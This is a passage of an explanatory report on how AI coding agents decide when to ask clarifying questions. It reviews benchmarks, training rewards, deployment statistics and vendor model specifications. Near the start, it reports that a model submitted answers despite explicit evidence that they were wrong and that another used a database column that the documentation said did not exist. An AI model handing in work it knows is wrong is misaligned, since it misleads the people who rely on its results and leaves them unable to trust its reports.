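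The models failed in different ways, which suggests that noticing a gap and deciding to ask about it are separate skills. The GPT models rarely asked. In one run, the documentation stated that a column called `economic_resilience` did not exist in the production database, and GPT-5.4 used the column anyway. Claude Opus 4.6 noticed more problems but didn't always act on them. On the database tasks, the researchers classified 20 of its failures as pursuing the wrong goal or inventing information, and in eight of these it submitted its answer despite explicit evidence that the answer was wrong.

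The benchmark also shows why an agent can't ask all its questions before it starts work. When Claude Opus 4.6 could read the text of the database tasks but not explore the database, its recall fell from 61% to 11%. Recall fell least for contradictions, since both conflicting statements are often in the request.

Trinh and colleagues then trained Qwen3 32B to ask better questions. The model earned 0.3 points for each question that targeted a blocker and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of a task, it also earned points equal to the share of blockers it had found. With four blockers, a relevant question is worth 0.3 + 0.25 points, so asking a question raises the expected reward when the chance that it is relevant exceeds 0.1 / 0.65, or about 15%. Training improved precision, recall and the share of tasks solved. Training on database tasks also improved results on software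 tasks, and vice versa, although each test set had only 30 tasks.

Newer models do far better. This table compares the paper's combined scores with the early December 2026 ranking on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page, which appears to use the same measure.

| Model | Score in the paper | Score in the December ranking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 4 | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9 | 9.7 |
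| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24 | 38.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 29 | 39.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Not tested | 57.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not tested | 65.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Not tested | 77.3 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | Not tested | 79.7 |

The paper concluded that no frontier model had closed the gap between solving a task with full information and knowing when to ask. That conclusion is out of date, because the best current scores are about as high as the four older models' scores with full information. Some of the increase probably comes from changes to the test or its settings, since the score for Claude Opus 4.6 rose by 14 points although the model did not change. Developers may also have trained newer models on similar tasks, since 200 of the test's 300 tasks are public.

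A high score also doesn't mean that an agent will ask in ordinary use. Scale Labs tells each agent that it can and should consult a knowledgeable person about anything it can't resolve. The manager's sentence includes no such instruction.

### How often deployed agents ask

The best public data on real use come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers late 2025 and early 2026. In a sample of 500,000 Claude Code sessions, the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it also stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. This roughly fits the decision rule, if complex tasks have more gaps and take more work to redo.

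Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons for stopping, and these were the most common:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before an action | 11% |

Only 13% of the agent's stops were explicitly about a defective request, though some of the stops over a choice between approaches must also have come from requests that left the decision open. Of the human interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, and the agent should probably have asked first in some of these cases.

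The figures can't show whether the agent asked at the right moments. Anthropic warns that some questions may have been unnecessary and that features such as Plan Mode may have affected the results. To judge the timing, researchers would also need to know what happened when the agent didn't ask.

The data do help estimate how disruptive an interruption would be. The median turn, from the moment Claude Code starts working until it stops, lasted about 45 seconds, so the user was often still at the keyboard. But the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in about three months, and the user is more likely to be away during such long runs. Experienced users let the agent run without approving each action in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for newer users, but they also interrupted it more often, in 9% of turns instead of 5%. They seem to prefer stepping in when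 something looks wrong over answering a prompt at every step.

Only 0.8% of the tool calls that Anthropic examined from its customers' agents appeared irreversible, but even one of those could delete a database. An agent that asked before each of them and otherwise used its judgment would rarely interrupt people.

### What developers tell their models

Anthropic writes in the same report that it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous, and it encourages other developers to do the same. It also publishes a constitution, a long description of the values and behavior it wants from Claude. *Claude's new constitution* (2026) says that Anthropic uses the constitution in training and explains its reasons there, but that Claude may not always live up to it.

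OpenAI's guidance puts more weight on limiting the damage from a wrong guess. Its *Model Spec* (2025), the public description of how the company wants its models to behave, said models should consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, ask clarifying questions as appropriate, and control side effects. In March 2026, OpenAI added that an agent with underspecified instructions should fill in details itself while controlling its effects on the real world.

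OpenAI revised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to understand human intentions well enough to use good judgment where their instructions don't cover a situation. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. Under the new text, a model should follow both the letter and the spirit of an instruction. If a request is ambiguous, the model should try to satisfy every interpretation, and it should seek clarification as needed or offer a safer alternative. It should also check with users who might not stand by their request after thinking about it.

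The rule about controlling and communicating side effects has moved from the root level, which no user could override, to the user level, where an explicit instruction can override it. This could matter for the manager. Mowshowitz regrets the change, but reports a Claude Opus model's assessment that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already do. Under a new root-level rule, a model should treat side effects as real even if the task looks like a test, unless somebody explicitly says otherwise. This seems useful for an agent that might mistake a production database for a test database.

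The two companies' advice fits different parts of the decision rule. Anthropic's advice stresses asking the question, while OpenAI's adds taking a reversible step and choosing a safer alternative. Neither gives a threshold, and terms such as "as needed" leave the hardest judgment to the model. The HiL-Bench ranking can't show which approach works better, because the companies' models differ in many other ways and neither company's models consistently rank above the other's.

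A company can put its own threshold in the project's instruction file, since no vendor can know how much harm a lost record would do to that company. The instruction could read: "Ask before any action that we couldn't undo within an hour. Otherwise choose the option that is easiest to reverse, continue, and list your assumptions at the top of your final message." This avoids the unreliable probabilities, but the agent still has to recognize that an action is irreversible.

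## Which questions help, and how much the answers recover

A question is useful when the answer changes what the agent does and the user can provide that answer. Vijayvargiya and colleagues call these properties task relevance and answerability, in the same paper that ranked the kinds of missing information.

"Should the foreign key from `orders` to `users` use CASCADE or SET NULL?" is a bad question for the manager. A foreign key links an order to its customer, and this setting decides whether deleting a customer also deletes their orders. The answer matters a great deal, but she probably doesn't understand the question and may pick an option at random.

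A good question about the same decision is, "After I remove a customer, will you still need to see who placed their old orders?" She can answer that from her own work. If she says yes, the agent can't simply delete the records, and "remove" more likely means blocking logins. Asking whether the script should print its progress would have the opposite fault, because she could answer easily but wouldn't care about the result.

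### What users can answer

To find out how the two kinds of question differ, Vijayvargiya and colleagues had GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 nano write questions about 500 issues that had information removed. GPT-5 then compared each question with the shortened issue and the original. A question counted as answerable if only the original contained the answer, redundant if the shortened issue also contained it, and unanswerable if neither did.

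The researchers found 60 features that differed between answerable and unanswerable questions, and grouped them into four traits. In the table, "stack trace" means the list of function calls that led to an error.

| Trait of answerable questions | Answerable request | Unanswerable request |
|---|---|---|
| They ask for evidence the user can share | The stack trace | The order in which internal components run |
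| They ask for a precise value | The Python version in use | The best Python version |
| They ask for something small | A ten-line script that shows the problem | A description of the whole architecture |
| They ask for something the user can do or see | The output of a test command | What would happen after a rewrite |

As the number of questions grew, the success rate leveled off and a smaller share of the questions could be answered.

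This definition of answerability is narrow because it assumes the user knows exactly what the original issue contains. A question about the Python version counts as unanswerable if the issue doesn't mention the version, even though a user can look it up in seconds. A real user may also know less than the issue contains.

### Training a model to ask

The researchers then trained CLARITI, a version of the small open-weight model Qwen3 8B that only writes questions. A separate agent does the coding. After learning from 3,000 examples, the model still often asked about things the request already contained, or reused generic questions. The researchers corrected this with reinforcement learning, which rewarded each set of questions for four qualities:

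1. Non-redundancy is the share of questions that the request doesn't already answer.
2. Diversity is the share that don't resemble other questions in the set or questions about other issues.
3. Answerability is the share that the original issue answers.
4. Relevance is the average importance of the information requested, with weights from the Shapley ranking.

The reward is the average of the four scores, but a set of questions that fails an early check gets zero. Without the first check, the model could have raised its answerability score by asking for information it already had. Rewarding the agent's final success would have been impractical because each set of questions would have needed a complete coding run.

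The table shows the results on 250 shortened issues from projects outside the training data.

| Source of questions | Issues solved | Questions per issue | Answerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 0 | |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 | 33.9% |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 | 36.9% |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 | 37.3% |
| None, but with the complete issue | 41.6% | 0 | |

CLARITI matched GPT-5 while asking 41% fewer questions, and solved only three more of the 250 issues. The paper stresses that with CLARITI the agent reached 88% of the score it gets when the issues are complete, but it reached 54% of that score without asking anything. CLARITI's questions recovered 75% of the loss caused by the missing information, and GPT-5's recovered 69%.

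The saving probably comes from asking more useful questions. CLARITI devoted 26.4% of its questions to error information, the top-ranked kind, compared with 10.2% for GPT-5. Even so, a user would have read three questions from CLARITI and could have answered only about one, by the paper's definition of answerable.

The agent solved 32.0% of the issues when the researchers left out the relevance reward and 24.4% when they left out the answerability reward. They conclude that unanswerable questions do harm, but this is doubtful because answerability fell by only about three percentage points, to 34.1%, and GPT-5 nano's questions were no more answerable but helped considerably more.

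### Measuring quality and efficiency

In *ClarifyCodeBench*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured whether models ask the right questions early and then stop. They deleted one to three pieces of information from each of 419 programming puzzles and wrote a key question and answer for each piece. In every round, a model either asks one question or writes the code. If the question matches a key question, the model gets the answer. Otherwise, it gets a reply that the point is not ambiguous.

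The first measure, the turn-discounted key question rate (TKQR), rewards early key questions:

TKQR = [ Σ hᵢ / log₂(i + 1) ] / highest possible sum

Here hᵢ is 1 if question i matches a key question that the model hasn't asked before, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a puzzle has two gaps, and the model asks one useless question followed by both key questions. The sum is 0.63 + 0.50, or 1.13. Asking the key questions first would have given 1 + 0.63, or 1.63, so the TKQR is 1.13 / 1.63, or 0.69.

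The highest possible sum covers only as many questions as the model asked. A model that finds one gap out of three and stops therefore gets a perfect score. A second measure, optimal round adherence (ORA), penalizes stopping too early or too late:

ORA = exp[ −(n − K)² / (2σ²) ], with σ ≈ 0.425K

K is the number of key questions plus one for the round in which the model writes the code, and n is the number of rounds in which it asks a question. With two gaps, a model that writes code at once has n = 0 and K = 3, and scores 0.06. Because n leaves out the coding round, even a model that asks exactly the two key questions gets less than a perfect score. ORA ignores what the questions are about, so neither measure is enough alone.

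The table leaves out a second run of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning, which didn't improve its questions. An ideal model would have asked 1.65 questions per puzzle on average.

| Model | TKQR | ORA | Questions asked | Pass@1 after asking | Pass@1 with full text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.22 | 0.33 | 1.26 | 27.2% | 35.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 38.2% | 48.8% |
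| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.29 | 0.23 | 2.22 | 29.8% | 43.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 1.54 | 39.1% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.46 | 27.7% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 41.1% | 52.5% |

Most of the models asked too few questions, while Gemini asked more than enough but often the wrong ones. Puzzles with several gaps were especially hard. Among the models without extended reasoning, the best asked both key questions on only 8% of the puzzles with two gaps, and hardly any model found all the gaps in puzzles with three.

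Some of the key questions were unnecessary, though. One puzzle describes a stack of 100 cards, each labeled 0. The researchers deleted a sentence saying that the stack always has at least one card, and the model wrote code that started with an empty stack and crashed. But the request still mentioned the 100 cards, so the model had ignored a stated requirement. In another puzzle, the researchers deleted an example showing that ABC should become ABCBA. The model returned ABCCBA, although the text still asked for the shortest palindrome. The low scores are therefore partly due to models not asking questions that the request already answered.

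These models are also old and had no project to search. *CONTRA* (2026) reports a method that improved TKQR in four coding agents without further training. The method uses evidence from running code to identify choices that change a program's behavior, then selects the ones that still need the user's input.

### Clarifying whole software projects

*SWE-Clar* tests clarifying questions on larger jobs. Its 100 tasks come from software projects on the freelance marketplace Upwork, and each client paid at least $4,000. GPT-6 Astra extracted 512 requirements from the original requests and the conversations between clients and freelancers. Two human reviewers checked the tasks for consistency.

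In each task, the agent first inspects the supplied files and can ask a simulated client any number of questions. GPT-5.6 Luna plays the client, and another copy of the model reviews each reply before the agent sees it. The agent then ends the conversation and builds the software without further help. The agent passes only if the software passes every hidden test.

In a separate run that starts from the same conversation, the agent explains the requirements in response to exam questions. A judge model gives each explanation 1, 0.5 or 0 points, and the average is the agent's understanding score. The run is separate so that the exam questions don't give the agent hints while it builds.

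| Model | Tasks passed | Single requirements passed | Understanding score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67% | 88.5% | 87.5% | $5.39 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63% | 87.2% | 84.0% | $9.69 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60% | 86.7% | 84.3% | $11.03 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57% | 84.4% | 78.1% | $1.97 |
| Qwen-3.8 Max | 55% | 85.9% | 81.3% | $1.70 |
| GLM-5.3 | 54% | 82.4% | 76.8% | $1.39 |
| Kimi K3 | 49% | 82.2% | 76.9% | $1.34 |
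| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49% | 82.7% | 71.8% | $0.10 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 39% | 77.8% | 73.2% | $0.10 |

GPT-6 Astra's lead is uncertain because its confidence interval (58% to 76%) overlaps widely with those of the next models. It may also have had an advantage because it helped write the requirement questions, tests and reference programs. Because the scoring was strict, GPT-6 Astra failed a third of the tasks even though it satisfied almost nine in ten requirements.

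### How much the answers recovered

The researchers ran two models under three conditions to measure what the questions contributed.

| Model and information | Tasks passed | Single requirements passed | Understanding score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, no questions | 6% | 37.5% | 41.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, with questions | 49% | 82.7% | 71.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, complete requirements | 75% | 93.2% | 93.1% |
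| GLM-5.3 Flash, no questions | 5% | 36.0% | 35.1% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash, with questions | 39% | 77.8% | 73.2% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash, complete requirements | 71% | 91.1% | 96.2% |

Missing information lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's task success rate by 69 percentage points, and the answers recovered 43 of those points, or 62%. The share recovered is 81% if we count single requirements instead of whole tasks. The model failed 25% of tasks even with complete requirements, and those failures must have other causes, such as coding errors.

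The 6% figure probably overstates how badly guessing would work for a real client. The hidden tests run the software through a fixed interface, with particular commands, field names and error codes. An agent that can't ask has to guess whether a test expects a field called `customer_id` or `client`, and one wrong guess fails the whole task. A client who received good software with a different field name could ask for a quick change.

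Agents in the main experiment had instructions to ask about such details, so part of the rise from 6% to 49% comes from learning names. The researchers didn't test an agent that knew the interface but not the client's business rules, so the size of that part is unknown. Learning names can't account for the whole rise, because GPT-5.6 Luna still satisfied 37.5% of single requirements without asking.

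The simulated client was also unusually reliable. The reviewing model flagged 561 of 4,418 replies for revision. About 300 of the flagged drafts were wrong, but only about 58 were still wrong after revision. If a real client without a reviewer gave 300 wrong answers in every 4,418, there would be a 30% chance of at least one error in five replies.

In another respect, the client was less helpful than many people would be. It had instructions to answer only what the agent asked. If the agent requested the whole specification, the client was to ask which part it wanted to discuss, whereas a real client might have sent the document. The agents ended the conversation after the client had fully disclosed an average of only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements, depending on the model, so better questions could have recovered more.

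### Answers that agents misunderstood

An agent can misunderstand the answers it gets. The models incorrectly explained 2.8% to 6.4% of the requirements that the client had fully disclosed, and only partly explained another 2.4% to 14.9%. GPT-5.6 Luna had the most partial explanations, about 30 of 201.

An agent can also explain a requirement correctly and then write code that breaks it. This happened with 6.1% to 7.8% of all requirements. In one task, GPT-5.6 Luna correctly explained that the program should report an error for malformed historical data but accept a valid empty history. But its code first converted its input into a list, so an empty input of the wrong type became a valid empty list and the program reported no error.

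The researchers recommend turning each clarified requirement into a concrete check. If the manager says that customers who connect through their own programs are active, the agent can write a test with one such customer before writing the script. The test fails if the script blocks that customer, even if the agent has lost track of the manager's answer.

### Asking before the work or during it

In SWE-Clar, agents did much worse when they could alternate between asking and coding than when they asked their questions first. GPT-5.6 Luna's pass rate fell from 49% to 26%, and GLM-5.3 Flash's fell from 39% to 13%. GPT-5.6 Luna passed 30 tasks only when it asked first, and seven only when it could keep asking.

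The researchers suggest that agents confused old assumptions with new answers while revising their code. Agents may also have asked less thoroughly when they could ask again later. Both explanations fit the drop in GPT-5.6 Luna's understanding score from 71.8% to 59.0%.

Raghavendra and colleagues found a similar loss when their simulated user revealed requirements gradually. GPT-5.5 solved 48.0% of the 75 tasks when it had all the instructions at once but only 24.7% when it received them gradually, and its cost per task rose from $2.78 to $9.84. Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 50.7% to 26.7%, while the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost only 2.5 points. When a more accommodating simulated user gave requirements on request, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 each still solved only 29.3%.

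That benchmark measures the harm from late requirements more than from late questions, because the user largely decides when to reveal the requirements. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) controlled the timing by inserting the missing information after a fixed share of the steps that the agent normally needed with complete instructions. The table shows the share of coding tasks that agents solved in at least one of three attempts.

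| Missing information | Never given | Given at 10% | Given at 50% | Given at 90% | Given in the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 46% | 86% | 67% | 71% | 83% |
| Constraint | 56% | 81% | 74% | 74%→68% | 81% |
| Input | 63% | 100% | 79% | 75% | 83% |

In the constraint row, the arrow shows the change between 70% and 90% of the steps.

Early answers helped most, but late ones were still better than none. These coding results contradict the claim in the paper's abstract that any answer after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than never asking. However, the results come from only 18 task variants and three older models, and the 100% for early input shows how noisy they are. On a different benchmark, which has short tasks with outside tools, learning the goal after 70% of the steps no longer helped.

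An agent that gets a late answer during a coding task can still succeed by rewriting its code. But if it deletes the accounts before the manager answers, the answer won't help unless there is a backup.

The best time to ask therefore seems to be after the agent has looked at the project but before it changes anything. In HiL-Bench, agents missed most gaps if they couldn't explore first. The SWE-Clar results are consistent with this, because its agents could also inspect the files before asking. Some requirements will still arrive late. In the original Upwork conversations, an average of 69.2% of the requirements missing from the first request came up in the first quarter, and the rest came later.

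### Simulated users and real ones

All these success rates depend on simulated users, who tend to be easier to work with than people. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 simulated users bring the same 165 customer-service tasks to one agent. The agent's success rate was 63.6% with people and higher, up to 77.8%, with most general-purpose models playing the user. The simulated users volunteered more details at the start and complained less. Of the messages people wrote, 29% were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. The researchers warn that the results may not extend to coding.

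*SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) gave simulated users the beginning of a recorded coding session and compared their next reply with the real developer's. Average similarity ranged from 26 to 53 out of 100, depending on the simulator.

The simulators also failed in different ways when the researchers replayed whole sessions with new agents. One that was given the developer's goals made requests earlier than the developer had in 77.5% of replays. The simulator from *SWE-Together* (2026), a benchmark that Meta built from recorded sessions, follows a script of the developer's messages. In 96.1% of replays, it let the agent continue at least once where the developer had stepped in.

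Simulated users can also be too easy to please. In an example from *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026), the user wanted image files and the agent delivered none, but the simulated user called the result "perfect". *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) describes current simulators as too cooperative and too similar to one another.

The model used to simulate the user can change a result. In Raghavendra and colleagues' benchmark, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 22.7% of tasks when Claude Opus 4.7 simulated the user and 30.7% when GPT-5.5 did. A difference of a few points between two agents is therefore weak evidence that one is better, unless it holds with several simulators.

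None of this tests what happens when the user doesn't know the answer. The client in SWE-Clar has the complete requirements, but the manager may never have heard of the retention rule. If the agent asks how long the company must keep customer records, she may guess, and the agent will treat her guess as a requirement. A better question would let her say she doesn't know and would ask who does. Recovery rates from simulated users are probably too high for questions like this one.

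Real users also change their minds. When a client in the Upwork conversations had changed a requirement, SWE-Clar used the final confirmed version, so its simulated client never reverses a decision. Kim and colleagues' simulator can drop a request, but only for reasons found in the recording. The manager might approve a ninety-day limit and withdraw it the next day, when she sees her largest customer on the list. If the agent has only blocked logins, it can follow her new instruction in a minute.
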